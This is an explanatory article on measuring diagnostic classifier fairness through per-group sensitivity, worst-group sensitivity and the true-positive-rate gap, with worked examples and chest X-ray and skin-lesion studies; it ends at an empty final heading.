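# Judging diagnostic classifiers by worst-group sensitivity and the true-positive-rate gap

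## What sensitivity measures, and why it is compared between patient groups

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or blood results, to label the patient positive (the disease is present) or negative (it is absent). Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it labels positive. Machine-learning researchers call this the true positive rate, or TPR. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% misses one in ten patients with the disease.

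A classifier may miss more cases in some patient groups than in others. It might find 95% of the cases in men but 80% in women, or do worse on images from one make of scanner. To check, researchers group patients by a recorded attribute such as sex, age band, race, skin type or scanner, and calculate the sensitivity within each group. Mean group sensitivity is the unweighted average of these sensitivities, worst-group sensitivity is the lowest, and the TPR gap is the highest minus the lowest. Most of the published work concerns medical imaging.

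### The two-by-two table

All the basic rates come from one table that compares the classifier's predictions with the patients' true conditions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the real example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data cover 894 women, and a woman is classified as positive if ADNEX gives her a probability of malignancy of at least 10%.

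| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Called negative | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

From these counts:

- Sensitivity is 414 / 434 = 95.4%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the classifier calls negative, is 296 / 460 = 64.3%.
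- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of patients without the disease whom the classifier calls positive, is 164 / 460 = 35.7%. It equals one minus specificity.
- Prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease, is 434 / 894 = 48.5%.
- Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, is (414 + 296) / 894 = 79.4%.

The columns depend on an independent judgment of who has the disease. Older texts call this the gold standard, but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many writers now prefer "reference standard" because the judgment can be doubtful. If the reference standard misclassifies a patient, that patient is counted in the wrong column, and no calculation on the table can detect the error.

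Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column, so the 460 women with benign tumours have no effect on it. It therefore does not change merely because a disease is rarer in one population than in another. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* illustrates this with a test of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in two populations of 1,000 people. Where half the people are sick, the test finds 450 cases and raises 100 false alarms, so 82% of its positive results are correct. Where 5% are sick, it finds 45 cases and raises 190 false alarms, so only 19% of its positive results are correct. Its sensitivity is 90% in both, provided that the reference standard is the same and the populations are otherwise similar. Accuracy, by contrast, depends on how common the disease is. In the second population, a classifier that called everybody negative would miss every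 case but be 95% accurate, compared with 80.5% for the test. Since disease is often more common in one patient group than in another, sensitivity is a more natural measure than accuracy for comparing groups.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Like most such models, ADNEX gives each patient a score, in this case a probability. A patient counts as positive if her score is at or above the decision threshold. If doctors lowered the threshold from 10% to 5%, every woman already counted as positive would stay positive and others might join them, so sensitivity and the FPR could each rise or stay the same, but not fall. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the classifier and the threshold, and changing the threshold can widen or narrow the gap in sensitivity between groups.

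The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the FPR at every possible threshold, so the area under it, or AUROC, does not depend on choosing one threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank patients no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

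AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a poor guide to missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91. But no woman could then reach the 10% threshold, so sensitivity would be zero. A milder version of this problem can occur in a single patient group if its sick members generally score higher than its healthy members but lower than sick patients in other groups. A smaller share of them would then reach the common threshold.

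### When a missed case is the costlier error

In screening and triage, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues this for triage, where software would rank patients before a clinician sees them. If the software wrongly labels a patient healthy, that patient gets lower priority and waits for care. If it flags the wrong disease, the patient still reaches a clinician, who can use other symptoms and data to correct the mistake.

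How much worse a miss is than a false positive depends on the decision, and can be calculated from the risk threshold for acting. Choosing advanced surgery for any woman with at least a 10% chance of malignancy means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, and so valuing the benefit of a needed operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, a threshold *t* sets the harm of a false positive at *t* / (1 − *t*) times the benefit of a true positive. Discussions with clinicians in different countries produced ADNEX thresholds from 5% to 40%. The ratio of benefit to harm is 19 to 1 at 5% and 3 to 2 at 40%, so even for cancer, informed people differ more than tenfold on how much worse a miss is.

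Above a threshold of 50%, a false alarm weighs more than a miss. Such a threshold makes sense where the treatment is burdensome and brings even sick patients little benefit. The triage argument also weakens where a clinician examines every patient, since the clinician may catch cases the classifier misses. And where a disease is rare, false alarms can do more total harm than misses because there are so many of them, as with the 190 false alarms for 45 cases found.

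Anyone who compares groups on sensitivity alone assumes that missed cases matter most. Two groups can have equal sensitivity while one has far more false alarms, a difference visible only in each group's false-positive rate (FPR).

### The "no finding" label

Chest X-ray research has a convention that reverses the usual two-by-two table by counting images without disease as positives. The large public image collections have labels for particular diseases and a "no finding" label for images with none of them. Software extracted most of these labels from radiologists' written reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) treated "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as negative, and set "no finding" to 1 whenever no disease label was positive. An image therefore counted as healthy if its report raised only one possible disease and left it uncertain.

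When the classifier's target label is "no finding", a positive call means "healthy", so a false positive is a sick patient whose disease the classifier missed. The rates translate as follows, where the false negative rate (FNR) is one minus the TPR.

| Rate for "no finding" | What it measures | Equivalent for "any disease" |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | Share of sick patients called healthy | One minus sensitivity |
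| FNR | Share of healthy patients called sick | FPR |
| TPR | Share of healthy patients called healthy | Specificity |

The 2021 study calls the first of these the underdiagnosis rate and the second the overdiagnosis rate. The gap between groups in the underdiagnosis rate is the same size as the gap in sensitivity to any disease, because each group's rate is one minus its sensitivity, but the worst-off group is the one with the highest rate. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions: the FNR for each named disease and the FPR for "no finding", which both measure how often the classifier misses patients with disease. A TPR gap for "no finding" compares how well the classifier recognises healthy people in each group, but it is easily misread as a gap in missed disease.

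### Where the group measures came from

The comparison of true positive rates entered machine learning as a test for discrimination in decisions such as lending and college admission. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two conditions. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *A* for the group. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

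P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In their lending example, *Y* = 1 means repaying a loan, which is the "advantaged" outcome, and people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. Having a disease is no advantage, but the same condition applies to diagnosis, so people who have the disease should have the same chance of the classifier detecting it whichever group they belong to.

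Hardt and colleagues argued against an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive calls to the same share of each group. A perfect diagnostic classifier would fail that criterion whenever the disease was more common in one group, but it would always meet the two new criteria. A useless classifier that called everybody positive would also meet both, so equality between groups is not evidence of quality.

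Checking either condition requires only the true outcome, the prediction and the group for each patient, so outsiders can audit a model without access to its workings. Such audits are limited, because the same paper proves that situations with different causes, and different grounds for being called fair, can produce identical data. The paper also ignores sampling error by assuming that the rates can be estimated very accurately, which a hospital with thirty positive cases in one of its groups cannot assume.

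*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how much true positive rates differ between men and women, rather than only whether they are equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies, trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text, and calculated the difference, or TPR gender gap, for each of 28 occupations. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so recruiting from its output would have increased an existing imbalance. The paper also notes that different pairs of rates can produce the same gap. For example, a gap of 20 points may mean 60% against 80%, or 70% against 90%.

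Reporting the lowest group's figure comes from separate research on models that must stay accurate when the mix of cases changes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They had pasted photographs of the birds onto water or land backgrounds, usually matching the bird's habitat. The network was right on 97.3% of test images on average and on 60.0% in its worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, supplied 56 of the 4,795 training images. The researchers then trained the network to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty to keep it from fitting the training images perfectly. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6%, and the average was 96.6%.

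Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by both the type of bird and the background. Accuracy within a group that contains only waterbirds is the share of those waterbirds that the network recognises, which is a sensitivity. If a medical dataset were divided the same way, into sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men, worst-group accuracy would be the lowest of the two sensitivities and two specificities. Worst-group sensitivity is calculated from only the groups of sick patients, so it would be the lower of the two sensitivities.

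Medical researchers adopted these measures more than they developed their own. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* (abstract on cancer.fr, 2026) found only 19 fairness metrics developed explicitly for health care. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) brought the TPR gap to chest X-rays. It took the definition for two groups from the study of biographies and, for attributes with more than two, subtracted the median of the groups' rates from each group's rate. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models that read retinal images, reports the difference between two groups as the "equal opportunity gap". *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) combines the two lines of research.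 It pools age, sex and race groups in a single list and adds a training penalty based on the group whose true and false positive rates deviate most.

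## How to calculate mean sensitivity, worst-group sensitivity and the gap

The calculations start from two counts in each group: how many patients have the disease, and how many of those the classifier detects. For group *i*, write *n*ᵢ for the number of positives and *d*ᵢ for the number detected. The group's sensitivity is *s*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ. With *K* groups, the three measures, and pooled sensitivity for comparison, are:

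- Pooled sensitivity: Σ*d*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ, the share of all positives that the classifier detects, whatever their group.
- Mean group sensitivity: Σ*s*ᵢ / *K*, the plain average of the groups' sensitivities.
- Worst-group sensitivity: min *s*ᵢ, the lowest of them.
- TPR gap: max *s*ᵢ − min *s*ᵢ, the highest minus the lowest.

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 patients with a disease, who fall into three groups.

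| Group | Positives | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 630 | 0.90 |
| B | 200 | 168 | 0.84 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 858 | 0.858 |

Pooled sensitivity is 0.858. Mean group sensitivity is (0.90 + 0.84 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.78, worst-group sensitivity is 0.60, and the TPR gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

Pooled sensitivity is also an average of the three sensitivities, but weighted by each group's share of the positives: 70%, 20% and 10%. If the classifier found ten more cases, pooled sensitivity would rise by 1 point whichever group they came from, but the mean would rise by 3.3 points if they were in group C and by about half a point if they were in group A. Pooled sensitivity is therefore the right figure for estimating how many cases a clinic with this mix of patients will miss, while the mean is useful to someone who thinks small groups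 should matter as much as large ones. The two are equal when every group has the same number of positives. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) made the groups equal in size by generating 850 synthetic melanoma images for each of 96 combinations of sex, age group and skin type.

### Variants of the gap

Many papers report a difference in sensitivity that is not the highest minus the lowest. They compare each group with some reference value, and the choice of reference changes the result. These are the differences for the three groups above:

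| Reference value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group (0.90) | 0 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Everyone outside the group | +0.14 | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Pooled sensitivity (0.858) | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Median group (0.84) | +0.06 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Mean group sensitivity (0.78) | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Group C's shortfall ranges from 18 to 30 points depending on the comparison figure, even though the counts are the same. Group B is above the mean, equal to the median and below the pooled figure, so a paper could describe it as favoured or disfavoured.

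In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured each group's TPR relative to the median group. Their summary figures are still comparable with a TPR gap because each is the difference between the most and least favoured groups, so the median cancels out: 0.06 − (−0.24) = 0.30.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with everyone outside it to test which groups differ significantly. *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses a different comparison group when a group combines attributes. It compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 or over.

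Software packages also use the name "equal opportunity difference" for different quantities. In Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, the function with that name returns the highest group sensitivity minus the lowest, here 0.30. An alternative setting returns the largest distance from the pooled value, here 0.26. AIF360, another library, has a function of the same name that subtracts the sensitivity of a "privileged" group from that of an "unprivileged" one. An analyst who made A the privileged group and combined B and C as the unprivileged one would get 0.76 − 0.90 = −0.14. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), which concerns type 2 diabetes, uses the name for one group's sensitivity minus that of all the others, which is −0.29 for group C.

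*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists several further summaries. One is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the groups' sensitivities from their mean. In the example, the mean absolute deviation is 0.12. It uses every group, whereas the TPR gap uses only the highest and lowest.

### Differences and ratios

Some papers divide the lowest sensitivity by the highest. The ratio in the example is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, and a ratio of 1 would mean that all groups have equal sensitivity. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, the documentation for a set of measurement tools, and *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) both use this ratio. Lum and colleagues divide the highest by the lowest, which gives 1.5.

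Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger value (0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33). Since the larger value is at most 1, one minus the ratio is never smaller than the difference, so a classifier that keeps it below 0.10 also has a gap below 0.10. The reverse does not hold. Sensitivities of 0.15 and 0.05 have a gap of only 0.10, but the classifier finds three times the share of cases in one group as in the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five teams why they had used differences, and all five had followed earlier work.

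For a diagnostic classifier, the case for the ratio is weaker than this suggests, because the ratio depends on whether one counts the cases found or the cases missed. The classifier finds 60% of cases in group C and 90% in group A, a ratio of two-thirds, but it misses 40% and 10%, a ratio of four. At sensitivities of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio is 0.99, which looks nearly equal, though the classifier misses cases twice as often in the second group. The size of the difference is the same whichever way one counts. Anyone who reports a ratio has to say which rate it compares.

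### Why gaps from different papers are hard to compare

Two papers may both subtract the lowest sensitivity from the highest but divide their patients into different groups, which can change the gap. If the hospital merged groups B and C, their joint sensitivity would be 228 / 300 = 0.76 and the gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.14. Merging groups can never widen the gap, and splitting them can never narrow it, because a merged group's sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivities of its parts and so lies between them.

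*CIRCLe* (2022), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, merged six skin types into "light" and "dark" before taking the difference. Ghosh and colleagues instead used smaller groups to evaluate a classifier that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. The share of successful candidates it wrongly predicted would fail differed by 1.6 percentage points between white and nonwhite candidates and by 1.1 points between men and women. Across eight combinations of race and gender, that share ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, a gap of 6.3 points.

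The rules about which groups to include matter just as much. If the hospital ignored groups with fewer than 150 positives, group C would drop out. The gap would then be 0.06, worst-group sensitivity 0.84 and the mean 0.87. Sutariya and Petersen let the user set the minimum size. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 20 labelled images per group, only one of which must show the disease.

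The decision threshold varies too:

- Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct.
- Yang and colleagues maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the FPR.
- Lotfinia and colleagues fixed overall sensitivity at 0.80 on a separate validation set.
- *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) fixed the FPR at 0.20 in the whole patient population.

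These rules can select four different thresholds for one classifier, and so produce four different gaps on the same patients.

### What each number leaves out

The gap does not depend on how high the sensitivities are, and it can shrink because the best group gets worse. On Watanabe and colleagues' synthetic melanoma images, a classifier called DeepGuide had a sensitivity of 0.060 for men and 0.049 for women, while one called MelaNet had 0.671 and 0.659. Both gaps are about 0.011, but DeepGuide missed about 95% of the melanomas and MelaNet about a third. Between skin types, DeepGuide's gap was 0.033 and MelaNet's was 0.132, so choosing by the gap alone would mean picking DeepGuide, which missed more than nine in ten melanomas in every skin type. MelaNet does better on the ratio of the lowest skin-type sensitivity to the highest, with 0.81 against DeepGuide's 0.48.

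Worst-group sensitivity does depend on the level of sensitivity, but only in the worst group. In the example, it would be 0.60 whether groups A and B had sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.84 or were also at 0.60. If a new version of the classifier found 100 fewer cases in group A, worst-group sensitivity would not change.

Mean sensitivity uses all the groups, but high sensitivity in some can offset low sensitivity in another. Nine groups at 0.90 and one at 0.40 have a mean of 0.85. The more groups there are, the less a single low value reduces the mean.

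The three measures are more informative together. With exactly three groups, they determine every group's sensitivity. The lowest is 0.60, the highest is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and the middle one is 3 × 0.78 − 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.84. With four or more groups, they still determine the lowest and highest, but not each sensitivity in between.

Mean sensitivity, worst-group sensitivity and the gap don't show which group does worst, even when reported together, and the worst group can differ between classifiers tested on the same images. DeepGuide and MelaNet both detected a larger share of melanomas in men, whereas a third classifier, SkinLesionDensenet, detected a larger share in women (0.53 against 0.43). Watanabe and colleagues mark the best and worst group beside each value, and Lotfinia and colleagues report them separately for the same reason. Lightning AI's tools include the two groups' identifiers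 in the result's name.

### Averaging over diseases, attributes and training runs

Many classifiers test for a dozen or more diseases at once, and papers then summarize the results across diseases. The order of the steps affects the final figures. Suppose the classifier in the example also tests for a second disease, for which the sensitivities of groups A and C are swapped.

| | A | B | C | Gap |
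|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Disease 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The average of the two gaps is 0.30, but the gap between the groups' average sensitivities is 0.09. The average of the two worst-group sensitivities is 0.60, while the lowest group average is 0.75. The gap between the averages cannot exceed the average of the gaps, and the two are equal only if one group always has the highest sensitivity and one group always has the lowest.

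Real data seldom meet that condition. In *CheXclusion*, the average gap between race groups was 0.226 over 14 labels, but the individual gaps ran from 0.119 for "no finding" to 0.440 for pneumonia. Because "no finding" is one of the labels, the average mixes 13 gaps in detection with one in specificity. Hispanic patients were below the median group for 9 of the 13 disease labels. In a collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the average gap between the sexes was 0.190, but the gap was 0.001 for a mass in the lung and 0.393 for an enlarged heart.

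The type of average also varies. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Gaps of 0.10 and 0.30 then average 0.22 instead of 0.20. In dermatology, *FairDisCo* (2022) extended older two-group measures to many diseases and skin types. *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the formula for one of them, the Equality of Opportunity Metric (EOM), which is the ratio of the worst group's sensitivity to the best group's for each disease, averaged across diseases. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* applies the EOM to a single disease by treating "diseased" and "healthy" as two classes, so the result is the average of a sensitivity ratio and a specificity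 ratio. If specificity were equal in groups A, B and C, this version would be (0.67 + 1) / 2 = 0.83, which makes the groups look more equal than the sensitivity ratio of 0.67 does.

The same study averages the EOM over age, race and sex, which can hide a drop for one of them. In its glaucoma results, FairBatch, a training method meant to make classifiers fairer, raised the EOM from 0.841 to 0.864 for age and from 0.869 to 0.911 for race, but lowered it from 0.912 to 0.856 for sex. The average still rose slightly, from 0.874 to 0.877.

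Similarly, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that one training method improved the average result for rare chest X-ray findings but changed which sex was worse off. Ghosh and colleagues take the lowest ratio across a classifier's possible outputs instead of averaging. This prevents a good result from masking a bad one, but the score then depends entirely on one output and two groups.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged each group's disparity over the five runs, which gives a more stable estimate of the disparities the training method produces. But if the worst group changed from run to run, the averaged disparities would show a smaller gap than a typical single model has, and a hospital installs a single model. A paper that averages over runs should therefore also report the gap and the worst group for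 each run.

### The minimum table to report

Readers can recompute nearly every figure above if a paper gives each group's number of positives, number of detected cases, sensitivity and FPR.

The count most often missing is the number of positives in each group. Bissoto and colleagues tested a classifier for enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays, and their table gives the number of images in each group but not the number showing an enlarged heart. Sensitivity was 0.39 ± 0.25 on the 1,696 images that also showed a collapsed lung, and 0.44 ± 0.11 on the 908 that also showed a lung lesion. The number of images alone cannot explain why the larger group has the less certain result. *Comp2Comp* (2026), a study of software that reads CT scans, reports a sensitivity of 100% for ages 18 to 21 in its bone density table, but that group has only one member. Anyone who calculated a TPR gap by age from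 that table without checking the counts would use this one person as the best group.

The FPR is necessary because a classifier can reach a high sensitivity by labelling more people positive. In Bissoto and colleagues' study, sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for white patients (0.60 against 0.43), but so was the FPR (0.11 against 0.06), so the higher sensitivity isn't necessarily an advantage for Black patients. They also used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by appearance and by the classifier's output. Sensitivity in these groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, a gap of 0.88. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 also had an FPR of 0.98, which means the classifier labelled almost every image in that group positive and was nearly useless there.

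A caption should state the threshold, how the authors chose it, and whether the counts are of patients or images. Lotfinia and colleagues count images, and one of their test sets has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, so a patient counts once for each X-ray. The caption should also say how many patients belong to no listed group. The three race groups in Bissoto and colleagues' table cover 16,217 of the 22,281 images.

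For the example, suppose that the classifier calls 10% of the healthy patients in every group positive. The table would then be:

| Group | Positives | Detected | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 200 | 168 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 858 | 0.858 | 0.10 |

Here the patients in group C get no compensation for their missed cases in the form of fewer false alarms.

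## What overall accuracy hides and what the group measures show

Accuracy combines a classifier's results on sick and healthy patients. If a fraction *p* of *N* patients have the disease, the classifier makes sensitivity × *pN* correct calls among the sick and specificity × (1 − *p*)*N* among the healthy. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

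Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights depend on how common the disease is. In the ADNEX data, 48.5% of the women had a malignant tumour, so sensitivity and specificity count almost equally, and accuracy is 0.485 × 0.954 + 0.515 × 0.643 = 0.794. If 5% of patients are sick, specificity has nineteen times the weight of sensitivity.

### How missed cases in a small group disappear

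Suppose that 10% of the patients in each group of the three-group example have the disease, and that specificity is 0.92 in groups A and B and 0.96 in group C, instead of 0.90 in all three.

| Group | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 6,426 | 0.918 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1,824 | 0.912 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 924 | 0.924 |
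| All | 10,000 | 0.858 | 0.924 | 9,174 | 0.917 |

Group C has the highest accuracy of the three groups, although the classifier misses 40% of its sick patients. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by nine to one, so having 30 points less sensitivity than group A lowers group C's accuracy by only 3 points, while having 4 points more specificity raises it by 3.6.

Overall accuracy further dilutes group C's missed cases because group A is seven times as large. The sick patients in group C are 100 of the 10,000 patients, so they determine only 1% of the score. If the classifier missed every one of them, overall accuracy would fall only from 0.917 to 0.911. A program that called every patient healthy would score 0.90.

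An overall accuracy of 0.99 does not rule out a serious problem in group C. With 10,000 patients, it means 100 errors, all of which could be missed cases in that group. Accuracy would have to reach 0.999, or ten errors in total, to guarantee a sensitivity of at least 0.90 in group C.

Calculating accuracy separately for each group removes the effect of group size but not that of the healthy majority, so group C still looks best. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes the effect of the healthy majority but not that of group size. For all 10,000 patients together it is 0.891, which still mostly describes group A. The shortfall in group C appears only when balanced accuracy is calculated separately for each group, giving 0.91 in A, 0.88 in B and 0.78 in C. Even then, group C's high specificity offsets part of its low sensitivity.

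The same thing happens with real images. The classifier for enlarged hearts that Bissoto and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.87, a specificity of 0.94, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The rounded figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that called every image negative would have had an accuracy of about 0.85. In one of the groups that their algorithm found, which contained many images with tubes and other support devices, accuracy was 0.91 and sensitivity was 0.15. Judged by accuracy alone, this would seem to be one of the classifier's better groups, but the classifier missed 85% of the enlarged hearts in it.

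The race groups also ranked differently by accuracy than by sensitivity. Sensitivity was highest for Black patients, but accuracy was lowest for them, at 0.83 compared with 0.87 for white patients.

### When accuracy differs only because prevalence does

The opposite mistake is to see a difference in accuracy and conclude that the classifier works less well in one group. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, rearrange the formula to show how this can go wrong:

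accuracy = specificity + (sensitivity − specificity) × prevalence

As a disease becomes more common, accuracy falls if sensitivity is below specificity and rises if sensitivity is above it, even though the test still detects the same share of sick people and clears the same share of healthy people. Prevalence makes no difference to accuracy only when sensitivity and specificity are equal.

In one study, the exercise electrocardiogram, a test for coronary disease, had a sensitivity of about 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.91. At those rates, its accuracy would be 0.894 among patients of whom 5% have the disease, 0.755 where half do and 0.631 where 90% do. Its accuracy in the study was 0.711, because 227 of the 350 participants had coronary disease. The researchers would have reported a higher accuracy for the same test if they had recruited a smaller proportion of people with the disease.

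Grunau and Linn use a sensitivity of 0.21 and a specificity of 0.91 for a blood test for prostate cancer, and estimate that 40% of men have the cancer at 50 and 80% at 70. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at both ages, accuracy is 0.63 at 50 and 0.35 at 70. An audit by age would show a gap of 28 points in accuracy and none in sensitivity.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of any published difference in accuracy could come from prevalence. In Bissoto and colleagues' data, the share of images with an enlarged heart ranged from 10% to 24% across the groups defined by recorded attributes. If sensitivity were 0.47 and specificity 0.94 in every group, accuracy would range from 0.89 down to 0.83. The actual range was about 0.94 to 0.80, so differences in prevalence could account for nearly half of it. Differences in prevalence can't account for the range in sensitivity,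 which was 0.39 to 0.60.

Sutariya and Petersen ran into this problem when they tested their toolbox on ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 80% of the images to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and tested it on the rest. They set the decision threshold to the share of lesions that were malignant. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not, and they attributed the differences in accuracy mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group.

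That is a good reason to distrust the accuracy figures, but weaker evidence that the network worked equally well for every group. The toolbox could not calculate a confidence interval for some groups, and a test on few malignant lesions can easily miss a real difference in AUROC. Groups with equal AUROCs can also have different sensitivities at a shared threshold, so one would have to compare sensitivities to find out whether the network missed more cancers in some groups.

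### *CheXclusion*: good overall scores and large gaps

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether chest X-ray classifiers with good overall scores also detected disease equally well in different groups of patients. They used three public collections: MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images of 65,079 patients), CheXpert, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. On each, they trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network, to estimate the probability of 14 labels at once. They trained another model on all three collections combined, using the eight labels common to all of them. For every model, they used 80% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and choosing thresholds, and 10% for testing, with no patient in more than one part.

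On MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the collections with data on patients' race and insurance, AUROC averaged 0.834 over the 14 labels. Yet the TPR gap averaged 0.226 between race groups, 0.100 between types of insurance and 0.072 between the sexes. The race gap reached 0.440 for pneumonia. White patients had sensitivity at or above that of the median group for 9 of the 13 disease labels. Women had lower sensitivity than men for 10 of the 13, and patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were below the median for 10.

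Comparing the collections shows how little the overall score reveals about the gaps.

| Collection | Average AUROC | Average gap by sex | Average gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.840 | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.834 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| CheXpert | 0.805 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| All three together | 0.859 | 0.045 | 0.215 |

The NIH and MIMIC-CXR models had almost the same AUROC, but the average gap between the sexes was more than twice as large on the NIH images. For an enlarged heart, the NIH model had an AUROC of 0.915, one of its highest, but a gap of 0.393 between the sexes. The model trained on all three collections had the highest AUROC and the smallest gaps, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign that mixing sources reduces bias. But its averages cover eight labels rather than 14, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of labels.

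They also tested a common explanation for such gaps, that a classifier does worse on groups that supply few of the training cases. For each of 33 groups, they checked whether sensitivity was relatively higher for diseases in which the group made up a larger share of the positive cases. The correlation was significant for only six groups. In the NIH data, women made up 45% of patients with a collapsed lung and 45% of those with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Sensitivity for women was 4.7 points higher than for men on collapsed lung, but 15.5 points lower on consolidation.

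The size of the race gap is uncertain because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of six groups, and the smallest group, Native American patients, supplied only 0.29% of the images. At most about a hundred of those images were in the test set, and only some would show any given disease. Sensitivity calculated from a handful of patients can be very high or very low, as the gap of 1.00 between age groups for emphysema in the NIH collection suggests. The gaps by sex and insurance are less affected because the groups are larger. Lotfinia and colleagues later found no significant race difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals, which also raises doubts about what the race gaps mean. Errors in the software-extracted labels may have widened or narrowed any of the gaps.

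### A model that matched radiologists

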